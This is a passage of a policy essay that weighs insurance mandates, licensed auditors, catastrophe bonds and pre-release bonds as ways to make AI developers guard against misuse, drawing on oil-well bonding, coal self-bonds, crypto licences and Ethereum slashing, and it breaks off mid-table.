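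Insurers learned less than officials had hoped, even from the claims. An insurer often supplies the lawyers who oversee the investigation of an attack. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which precautions were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. As a result, insurers have little evidence about which precautions work best.

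Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some precautions every customer should take, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

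Trout also argues that insurers have priced the overall risk well. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya cyberattack, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, below insurers' usual target of 40% to 60%. NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, but much of that fell on ordinary property insurance, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, so the 2017 figure is a weaker test of cyber insurers' pricing than it appears. In any case, an insurer can profit well from careless customers if it charges them enough.

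Neither side has compared attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, which would be the best test. The available figures can settle little. In a 2025 IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked proper controls on who could use it. An insurer would also need to know how many companies without a breach lacked those controls. If that figure was also 97%, the controls might make no difference.

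Insurers have probably spread a few sensible precautions, as Trout argues, but Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that insurers have not discovered which precautions work. Both sides want companies to disclose more about their safeguards and incidents, since insurers can't learn from attacks that nobody reports. They also accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, as Schwarcz wrote in earlier work with the law professor Kenneth Abraham.

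### Which conditions hold for AI misuse?

Insurance has worked best where insurers could see how careful their customers were and the customers could control the danger, as with reactor owners, employers, and drivers who agreed to monitoring. For reactors and workplaces, the law also made clear who would pay after an accident, and customers could not easily escape inspection by changing insurers.

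| Condition | AI service that a company runs itself | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can see the precautions | Yes, from tests and records of use | Only those taken before release |
| The customer controls the danger | Partly, because criminals disguise what they are doing | Only until release |
| Claims reach the responsible company | Sometimes, if records show that its model was used | Rarely, because few victims can identify the model |
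| The customer can't avoid the insurer | Only if the law requires insurance and the company sells in the country | Only if the publisher has business there |

A company that runs its own model could be a reasonable customer for an insurer. The insurer could hire people to try to misuse the model and make better monitoring a condition of cover. These checks would have to change often because fraudsters, like hackers, adapt.

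Kidnap insurance is probably the insurance most like cover for AI misuse, because in both cases somebody causes the loss on purpose. Kidnap insurers have tried hard not to encourage kidnappers, and Trout reports that scholars think this was possible because only a few insurers dominate the market. A small group of AI insurers might cooperate similarly, for instance by sharing reports of new frauds. But a company buys kidnap insurance to protect its own employees, whereas an AI company would be insuring against harm to strangers.

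Published weights are much harder to insure in a way that improves safety. A higher premium the following year would not prevent misuse of copies people already have. Claims could also arrive years later, as they did with asbestos.

The bigger difficulty is that an insurer has no reason to prevent harm it won't have to pay for. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The comments, which were not made on the institute's behalf, warn that AI insurance probably won't work unless the law also makes companies liable. If the retired woman can't show which model produced the false face, the publisher's insurer will never receive her claim. So the insurer could sell the publisher a cheap policy and ask few questions.

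An insurer that expected large claims, perhaps because a model could help someone attack a hospital, might refuse to cover the model's release until the publisher had tested it. That would be useful, but a regulator could require the same tests without waiting for victims to trace their losses to the model.

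## Would insurers cover advanced AI, and on what terms?

An insurer can press a developer to test a model only if it is willing to sell the developer a policy. But in 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from the ordinary business policies that had covered it by default.

### The retreat from general policies

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure somebody or damage property. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes. Until recently the forms didn't mention AI, so they covered harm from AI like any other harm. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, so nobody had set a price for it. Trout's employer, the Artificial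 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led the report, and staff of other insurers and of AI developers were among the co-authors.

In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the form defines generative AI as any trained model that can create content or responses. Some insurers wrote their own versions. W.R. Berkley's excludes any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff claims that AI was involved.

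The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the figure and adds that more than 60 insurers had filed such requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, obtained approval and said it had no plans to use the exclusion. A lawyer quoted in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expects that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

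The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated, partly because existing policies were already paying some AI claims. But John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad AI exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

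### What specialist insurers sell

A few insurers do sell policies written for AI. CSIS describes their main terms.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree on an acceptable error rate beforehand |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
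| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, and the customer must pass tests every quarter against AIUC's own standard |
| AXA XL, as an addition to its cyber policy | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

These policies mostly suit a business whose own AI makes a mistake. A developer also has to worry about what strangers do with its model, and its possible losses are far larger. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and had to use its own money. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can be convenient for accounting and tax, and it often passes part of the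 risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. But the company still bears the risk that the captive keeps, so outsiders have less money at stake and less reason to check how careful the company is.

Deliberate misuse is harder to insure than error. Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, and they say insurance cannot replace law enforcement. Some cyber insurers pay businesses that lose money to deepfake fraud, but the victim buys this insurance, so its price doesn't affect the developer of the face generator. It also doesn't help people without a business policy, such as the retired woman who lost $80,000 on a video call.

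### Two proposals to make developers buy cover

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve very little. If the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million each for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if they could, and spend little on inspections. The largest developers would use their captives (insurers they own).

He therefore proposes an insurance mandate only for the few developers with the most advanced models, and only for named catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for those harms. It would have to buy this from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength, and could not insure itself through a captive.

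Insurers probably wouldn't sell that much voluntarily. Trout concludes from conversations with them that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, whereas cyber insurance of the same size typically costs $150,000 to $1.5 million. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form their own mutual and, if they refuse, make insurance companies form a pool that has to offer the cover at a higher price.

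Weil instead starts with the problem of who should judge whether a developer is safe. Under his plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would test models, monitor the developer during the policy, and make continued cover depend on the developer fixing any problems they found. They could hire the same specialists an auditor would. The developer would also pay part of each loss.

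Weil's plan mainly addresses harms that are reasonably likely and that private insurers can afford to cover, while Trout's addresses the disasters insurers usually exclude. A legislature could combine the two plans, but they need different amounts of money and different kinds of expertise.

Insurers have little reason to demand precautions against harm for which developers are unlikely to be held liable. Suppose that misuse of a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 million would halve the chance, reducing expected harm by $2.5 million. If courts would make the developer pay after only one such incident in ten, its insurer expects claims of $500,000 a year. The precaution would save the insurer only $250,000, less than it costs, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it. Requiring the developer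 to buy $2 billion of cover would not change these figures. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold made this point in their 2025 comments on California's draft AI report, and it is why Weil's plan gives insured developers no immunity from lawsuits.

### Insurers or auditors?

Most legislators who want private oversight of AI have chosen licensed auditors rather than insurers. Their bills call these auditors independent verification organisations. A government would set the safety goals and license the auditors to check whether developers met them.

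| Scheme | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Makes the largest developers undergo assessments by federally licensed auditors | Introduced in July 2026 and in committee that September |
| SB 813 (California) | Would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Lets up to five licensed auditors certify AI systems, and lets companies use the certificate as evidence in court | In law since June 2026, with the pilot to start in July 2027 |
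| White House accord | Six companies promise to hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 |

LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the House bill waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. AI bills were generally moving slowly. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. That power would work on a hosted model, but not on weights that people had already downloaded.

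Reuters reported the White House promise on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due at the end of January, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors under these schemes. He expects them to shop for lenient auditors, as companies selling securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favourable rating before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could withdraw the licence of an auditor who passed everyone, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess the audits, and the schemes use private auditors because it lacks that expertise. An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it passes an unsafe developer.

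CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas these auditors would need a public licence. Connecticut's law and a similar Ohio bill also forbid an auditor's staff to own shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on an audit would still be risking its own money. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensed-auditor model, paid for the CSIS paper.

The reply answers only part of the objection. A ban on owning shares removes one conflict of interest, but an auditor that gives a large developer a failing result still risks losing that developer's next contract. Weil's own plan offers a reasonable compromise, which is to let an insurer hire an independent firm to do the testing. The auditor would then answer to the insurer, which loses money if the audit is wrong.

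Insurers, however, look for harm that will lead to claims, while an auditor told to check for dangerous abilities has to report them even if no victim could prove which model was responsible. This is a strong argument for auditing models with published weights, where such proof is so difficult.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI has few. The losses so far also vary widely. CSIS lists C$812 for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Weil points out that insurers covered the first satellites and the first commercial reactors without any record of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and can charge more when they have less evidence about the risk. A developer could then lower its premium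 by making its models easier to evaluate.

Trout's evidence from the Covid pandemic suggests that insurers can put a rough price on a danger they have thought of, such as help with a cyberattack, but may completely miss a new kind of misuse. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well. Property insurers lost heavily because they had not noticed that their policies exposed them to a pandemic. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of what models can do with weapons. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one where American pilots report near misses. Reports would be anonymous and would give companies some protection from penalties.

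Losses that occur together are a bigger problem for insurers than missing data. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and almost never more than $150 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that harms all of them. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion when a flaw occurs. The second case is plausible because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Misuse can produce the same pattern if criminals share a way around one model's safeguards.

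Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of ordinary businesses exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, at least for now. This protects the insurers but leaves customers to recover their losses from the developer, whose standard contract typically limits its liability to twelve months of fees. The limit doesn't bind people who have no contract with the developer and are harmed by someone using the model. The developer's own insurer would therefore face much of the concentrated risk that other insurers had declined.

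AI also changes quickly, but Weil argues that commercial policies last only a year and that insurers can reassess a developer whenever it starts a major training run or changes how it releases models. AIUC already tests its customers quarterly. However, insurers need to be able to examine the models. In June the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access and benchmarks had become too easy. Requiring developers to have insurance would help, because they could then hardly refuse insurers access.

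No private insurer has enough capital to cover the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer with a $2 billion policy loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so it has no reason to work harder to prevent the larger one. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep direct public oversight of extreme risks. He argues that the precautions insurers demand against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

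Some critics fear that governments would stop building their own expertise if insurers appeared to be managing the problem. Trout takes this concern seriously but replies that private and public rules can support each other, as when insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. The danger seems greatest when private approval brings legal immunity, as it would have under SB 813. If the private body made a mistake, victims would have neither the protection of a public regulator nor the right to sue.

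### Finding more money

Catastrophe bonds are one way to raise more money than insurers can offer. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that five leading developers start by paying about $10 million a year each. It assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. At that return, the combined $50 million a year would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each developer's payments would depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

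At those rates developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. The rates are high partly because an AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors would lose on the bonds just when they were losing elsewhere. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They also doubt that the bond market would reveal the true danger, since investors know much less about the models than developers do.

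A disaster is especially hard to define when it involves misuse. AI Frontiers considers three possible triggers for a payout: a court awarding damages, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining control of certain resources, or AI losses across the whole industry passing a set amount. A court may never award damages if nobody can identify the model. A terrorist who gets advice from a model on his laptop would not set off the second trigger. The third does not require naming a developer, but somebody still has to decide which losses AI caused.

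Developers could also share the cost of one another's disasters, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS describes an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. These amounts are based more on the nuclear scheme than on any estimate of the damage AI might do. Reactor owners are charged about $158 million per reactor, whereas five AI developers splitting $20 billion would each owe $4 billion. The government would have to collect that money right after an AI disaster, when investors might be pulling out of the whole industry. Moonshot, the Chinese publisher of the strongest open model, would presumably contribute nothing.

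Governments could pay for losses above the industry's share. The usual model is the federal terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the 11 September attacks. The government shares the cost of extreme losses, and total payments cannot exceed $100 billion a year. Weil notes that Congress could set a different limit for AI. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. They prefer that the industry pay first and that the government demand security measures or premiums in return for its promise to cover further losses.

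CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a scheme but wait for better data on incidents before setting the amounts. It also wants the law to define exactly which disasters qualify. Unclear terms can lead to long disputes, such as the years-long fight between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to its claim for the NotPetya attack. CSIS suggests covering a defined category of "foundation model failure". That wording could exclude misuse altogether, because a model that helps a criminal may be working as its developer intended.

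### Insuring a model after release

The insurer of a hosted model can require the developer to block a new kind of fraud, and threaten to cancel the policy if the developer doesn't. Once the weights are public, the insurer is left with whatever risk its earlier checks did not remove.

Weil says little about open weights, except that a decision to publish them would make the insurer reassess the developer. His argument that yearly policies are enough works for a hosted model, because its risk ends when the developer switches it off. Suppose a published model is likely to cause $10 million of insured harm in each of the next five years. A one-year policy would cost a little over $10 million. After a bad first year, the insurer could refuse to renew, and the developer could not reduce the danger to regain cover. The developer might also go out of business, leaving victims in the next four years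 without cover.

An insurance mandate for open-weight models would therefore need to require a multi-year policy that the developer pays for before release and the insurer cannot cancel. Five years would match the period of liability in the ARCH Act, the model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Such a policy might cost more than $50 million, and insurers dislike committing for that long. Weil's reassurance about extreme risks is also weaker for open-weight models, because he relies on monitoring and containment to reduce large and small harms together, and a developer can neither monitor nor contain a model after releasing its weights.

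Premiums might be too high for anyone to publish a model. Weil accepts that some developers who could not afford cover might have to slow down or change direction, and he calls that "the system working". He is right when the premium is high because the model is likely to do more harm than good. If a release would bring the public $100 million of benefits and $500 million of expected harm, a developer that cannot afford to insure it should not go ahead.

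But suppose that the expected harm is only $20 million and that the publisher earns $10 million from the release, perhaps by selling cloud services. The public would gain $80 million overall. The publisher would still not pay a $20 million premium, because most of the benefit goes to people who download the model for free, so the mandate would block the release despite that gain. Insurers would also charge extra for uncertainty. If they wanted five times the expected loss, as investors in the proposed bonds might, the premium would be $100 million.

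An insurer can also refuse to quote a price without showing whether the model is dangerous or the insurer is merely cautious. A regulator who banned a release would normally have to give reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. Trout seems to recognise this difficulty, since he calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory" and wants an insurer of last resort. A pool that had to offer cover would at least have to quote a price, and the government could pay part of it if it thought the release valuable enough.

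A premium high enough to prevent publication is therefore easiest to defend under a mandate as narrow as Trout's, which would cover only the most advanced models and catastrophic harm. Charging that premium for every open model would mostly stop small publishers whose models pose little danger. The premium for the face generator used to deceive the retired woman would probably be too low, however much fraud the generator made possible, because so few victims could trace their losses to it.

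## What does a bond paid in advance add?

A bond sets money aside before the activity starts. The money is therefore still there if an insurer refuses to renew its policy on a model whose weights are already public, or if the developer goes out of business before its victims sue.

### Cash, guarantees and promises

Suppose a driller must plug (seal) an oil well when it runs dry in ten years, at a cost of $50,000. The state wants to be sure the driller will do it. It can demand a $50,000 cash deposit and return it once the driller has plugged the well. It can accept a surety bond, under which another company, the surety, promises to pay up to $50,000 if the driller doesn't do the work. The driller pays the surety a yearly fee, perhaps $1,000, and agrees to repay whatever the surety has to pay. Or the state can accept a self-bond, which is only the driller's own promise, backed by accounts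 that look healthy.

| Security | Who pays if the driller leaves the well open | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The state keeps the deposit | The driller |
| Surety bond | The surety | The driller, or the surety if the driller is bankrupt |
| Insurance | The insurer, if the policy covers the loss | The insurer, apart from any deductible |
| Self-bond | The driller, if it still can | The driller, or the public if the driller is bankrupt |

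An insurer expects to pay some claims and spreads the cost over its customers, whereas a surety expects its customer to repay any claim it pays. The surety therefore examines the customer's finances much as a bank would and may ask for collateral. A surety bond creates less moral hazard than insurance because the driller still owes the money. But some drillers can't get one. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) reports that M&K Oil, a small company, had to post cash because no surety would back a bond of just $25,000.

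Paying in advance matters most when a company may close before the bill is due. If the driller thinks it has a 60% chance of closing within ten years, it expects to pay only $20,000 of the $50,000, and its owners have a reason to take their profits out early. With a cash deposit, the driller loses $50,000 if it abandons the well, whether or not it is still in business.

### The Texas drilling rule of 2001

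The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where drillers had long been able to avoid posting a bond. A driller with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and others could pay 3% of the bond's value or pledge personal property. A law passed in 2001 closed or narrowed these alternatives. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

The law required a bond whose size depended on the number or depth of a driller's wells, not on its assets. Boomhower calls this an insurance requirement, and a summary from his university, UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, describes it as insurance for clean-up costs above the firm's own assets. The Texas House Energy Resources Committee's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 2020* gives the bond amounts as either $2 for each foot of well depth, or $25,000 for up to ten wells,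 $50,000 for up to 100 and $250,000 for more. Texas also provided for cash deposits and letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 2020*.

The law left two alternatives, both due to end in September 2004. Drillers could pay 12.5% of the bond's value, which came to $3,125 on the smallest blanket bond. Those with clean records could pay $1,000 if the regulator found that bonds were not available at a reasonable price.

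Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months long before, so Boomhower could compare the output of drillers that already had to comply with the output of those that did not yet have to. He also compared firms by size. The smallest fifth each had yearly revenue of no more than about $26,600, so even a $25,000 deposit would have taken nearly all of it. The results below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

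| Outcome | Small firms | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry each year, 2001 to 2002 | Smallest fifth: from 16.5% to 28.3% | Largest fifth: from 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Oil and gas output | Smallest 80%: down about 5% | Larger firms took over most of the lost production |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among firms that left | Smallest 80%: down 76% | All firms: down 65% |
| Violations of rules that protect water | Smallest 80%: down 33% | All firms: down 25% |

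Overall, the rule raised the share of firms leaving that year by five or six percentage points, from about 10%. The number of wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Small firms sold many of their leases, particularly the better ones. Some costly production stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on exit and output, because Boomhower mainly compared pollution before and after the change. But Louisiana, which had no such reform, did not see a similar fall in abandoned wells, so a national trend is unlikely to explain the fall in Texas. Large Texan drillers also showed no clear change in water violations (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). The fall in violations began in about June 2001, when the legislature had passed the law but nobody yet had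 to comply. Drillers may have been improving their records to get cheaper bonds, since sureties look at past safety, but a fall that early could also have had other causes.

These bonds were too small to pay for much. A driller with ten wells posted as little as $2,500 a well, while the state was spending about $14,300 to plug an abandoned well and clean up around it. Boomhower estimates the total harm from each abandoned well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on many assumptions. The rule probably worked largely by removing drillers that couldn't come up with $25,000 or find a surety willing to back them. A bond can therefore prevent harm much larger than the bond itself, but only if someone refuses to let firms operate without one.

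### When the money isn't there

For coal mines, a financial test is a poor substitute for money set aside in advance, because the companies that pass it in a boom can all fail in the same slump. American law has required coal companies to guarantee the restoration of their mines since 1977, but it lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, from companies that pass a financial test. In 2015 and 2016, after coal prices fell, three of the largest companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt. Wyoming held self-bonds of about $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch, and settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, or about 15% of the bonds' value. The public avoided the worst losses because the companies reorganised and replaced their self-bonds with other security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO),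 which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2018 that self-bonds still made up about 12% of the $10.2 billion held for coal mines, and suggested that Congress abolish them.

The usual problem with bonds for oil and gas wells has been that they are too small. GAO found in 2019 that the federal government held an average of $2,122 in bonds for each well on its land. Plugging a well and restoring the site costs about $71,000 on average, according to Bureau of Land Management (BLM) figures cited in *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, an article by the campaign group WORC. High Country News reported that one Colorado driller had posted $234,800 for federal wells that could cost more than $10 million to plug.

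A company can also sell an old well to a buyer that is less likely to plug it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommends requiring enough security from the start of a well's life, which would make the seller pay while it still had the money.

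The federal government raised its minimum bonds in 2024, to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a driller's leases in a state, and is now trying to reduce them. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning to the old amounts, which the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, gives as $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau argues that large bonds tie up money that companies could spend on drilling, and that it can demand more from risky operators when it reviews their bonds. Relying on reviews requires officials to notice trouble while the operator can still pay. The bureau has also given drillers until June 2027 to raise their existing statewide bonds to $500,000, so some may never have to raise them.

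The sums are much larger offshore. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) estimates that removing platforms and plugging wells in federal waters will cost $35 billion to $41 billion. In 2015, GAO found that bonds and similar security covered less than 8% of the expected cost. A 2024 rule would have required another $6.9 billion in security, but the bureau had not collected it when it proposed in March 2026 to cut the burden by $6.2 billion. The proposal would accept weaker credit ratings and base the security on an estimate with a 50% chance of covering the full cost, instead of 70%.

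The bureau's main argument is that earlier owners of an offshore lease stay liable for what was there when they sold it, so the current owner would not need to post extra security if one of them is financially sound. Opportune (2026), a consultancy, says taxpayers have rarely had to pay because earlier owners stay liable. The argument is fair where such an owner exists, but the bureau counts more than 30 bankruptcies of offshore companies since 2009 and says losses have recently grown because some failed companies' properties had no earlier owner to call on. The Interior Department (2026) says small businesses would have borne about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion, and these are also the companies most likely to be unable to pay for a clean-up themselves.

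Sureties have been worrying about the same risk. In 2024 a group of them demanded $250 million in collateral from W&T Offshore, a Houston driller, and it accused them of colluding, according to the trade magazine Offshore (2024). W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers* reports that two of them settled the next year without getting collateral and agreed not to raise their rates until the end of 2026. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that two others were not entitled to about $105 million, according to Martínez (2026), in *Oil Co. Needn't Give $105M To Bond Insurers, Judge Rules*. The ruling protects a driller from a sudden demand for cash that could bankrupt it. It may also make sureties slower to back other drillers, or lead them to ask for collateral at the start.

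### Licences and stakes in finance

American states already require bonds from companies that move customers' money, including many crypto firms. A model law that many states have adopted sets the bond at $100,000 or the average amount the company owes customers in the state, whichever is greater, up to $500,000. New York's crypto licence requires a bond or trust account in an amount the regulator chooses.

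These bonds can compensate the customers of a small company that fails, but not those of a large one. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it owed customers about $8 billion more than it had available. Bonds of $500,000 in all 50 states would have come to $25 million, or 0.3% of the gap. Most of the customers also used FTX's offshore exchange, which the state licences didn't cover. States publish little about how often customers collect on these bonds or whether bonded companies behave better. The same model law makes companies hold safe assets equal to what they owe customers, which probably protects customers more than the bonds do.

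Blockchains use deposits without anyone needing to know who posted them. On Ethereum, the computers that propose and vote on blocks are called validators, and each must deposit at least 32 ether. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks or votes loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network, a penalty called slashing. The two signatures prove the violation, so anyone can submit them and no court has to decide what the validator intended.

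The largest part of the penalty depends on how many others break the rules at about the same time. If a validator has deposited B, and validators holding S out of a total of T are slashed within about five weeks, it loses roughly

B × min(3S/T, 1).

The penalty rises with the share of all deposits held by the validators who break the rules together, so a mistake on one computer costs far less than a coordinated attack. If validators with 1% of all deposits break the rules together, each loses about 3% of its deposit, or 0.96 ether out of 32. If validators with a third of all deposits do so, they lose their entire deposits.

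By late 2025 Ethereum had slashed the deposits of only about 500 out of more than a million validators, mostly because operators had accidentally run the same validator on two machines. Validators almost always follow these few precise rules, but the deposits are not the only reason, since validators also earn income from following the rules and good software prevents most mistakes. The deposits did not stop validators from processing payments from Tornado Cash, the mixer under American sanctions, because no slashing rule forbade it. A slashing rule could not easily cover fraud either, since two signatures can prove that a validator contradicted itself but not that somebody lied to a customer.

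Some developers want AI agents to offer similar security. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard published in August 2025, lets people look up an agent and see whether others have checked its work. The checkers can put up deposits, but the standard leaves others to set the rules for forfeiting them. Suppose an agent that books flights posts $10,000, which it forfeits if it takes a payment and delivers no ticket. A customer spending $300 could trust it without knowing who runs it. But if the agent can take $300 from 100 customers before anyone complains, its operator gains $30,000 and loses $10,000. So the deposit has to exceed what the agent could steal before somebody stops it.

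A deposit can thus work despite the accountability gap, in which nobody can identify the person responsible. But it works only where the other party refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't posted one. The man who deceived the retired woman on a video call was pretending to be a police officer, so she had no reason to ask him for a deposit.

### A bond before publishing weights

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed in 1990 that anyone starting an activity with unknown environmental dangers should post a bond equal to the worst harm it might do. The government would return the money, with interest, as evidence showed that the danger was smaller. A bond of that size would end the publication of advanced AI, because no developer could deposit the cost of a catastrophe. A smaller bond could still make developers more careful, depending on what causes them to lose it.

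Suppose a company is about to publish a powerful model. Testing it thoroughly and removing dangerous material from its training data would cost $1 million and cut the chance that the model contributes to a serious attack within five years from 10% to 4%. The company will take these precautions if skipping them would add more than $1 million to its expected forfeits, so the bond must be at least $1 million divided by the increase in the chance of losing it.

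| What makes the company forfeit its bond | Added chance of forfeiture if it skips the precautions | Smallest bond that works |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor finds that it skipped them, and auditors catch half of such cases | 50% | $2 million |
| Someone proves that the model contributed to an attack, which is always possible | 6% | $17 million |
| The same, but proof is possible after only one attack in ten | 0.6% | $167 million |

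The last row is the most realistic for published weights because they are so hard to trace. If the police found several models on an attacker's computer, the law would have to specify whether each publisher forfeits its whole bond, a share or nothing. It would also have to specify whether it matters that the attacker could have used another model. A surety would want to know the answers before guaranteeing a bond.

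A bond against skipped precautions is much more like a bond for plugging a well, because it needs no proof of harm. It secures a rule about the company's conduct, but a regulator can enforce that rule before release. A legislature could also add a test of whether the safeguards work, which would penalise weak ones without waiting for someone to be harmed. Before release, the company would declare that nobody could restore certain dangerous abilities with, say, $10,000 of further training. It would forfeit part of the bond if an approved laboratory did so within six months. The laboratory would have to keep its method secret, and the company could reasonably object if the method had not existed when it released the model.

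The type of trigger also affects how long the bond must last. A bond tied to an audit need only last until the audit ends, which might take six months. A bond against harm should last as long as people might misuse the model. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Bonds, Letters of Credit, Cash Deposits, and Well-specific Plugging Insurance Policies*, a driller may use a prepaid, noncancelable insurance policy that lasts until the well is plugged. A published model has no such end point, so legislators would have to set a term, such as the five years in the ARCH Act.

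A long bond would be far more expensive for small developers than for large ones. Suppose the deposit earns 4% a year, a large company can raise money at 8%, and a start-up has to pay its investors 20%. The bond then costs the large company 4% of the deposit each year and the start-up 16%.

| Bond | Cost to the large company | Cost to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
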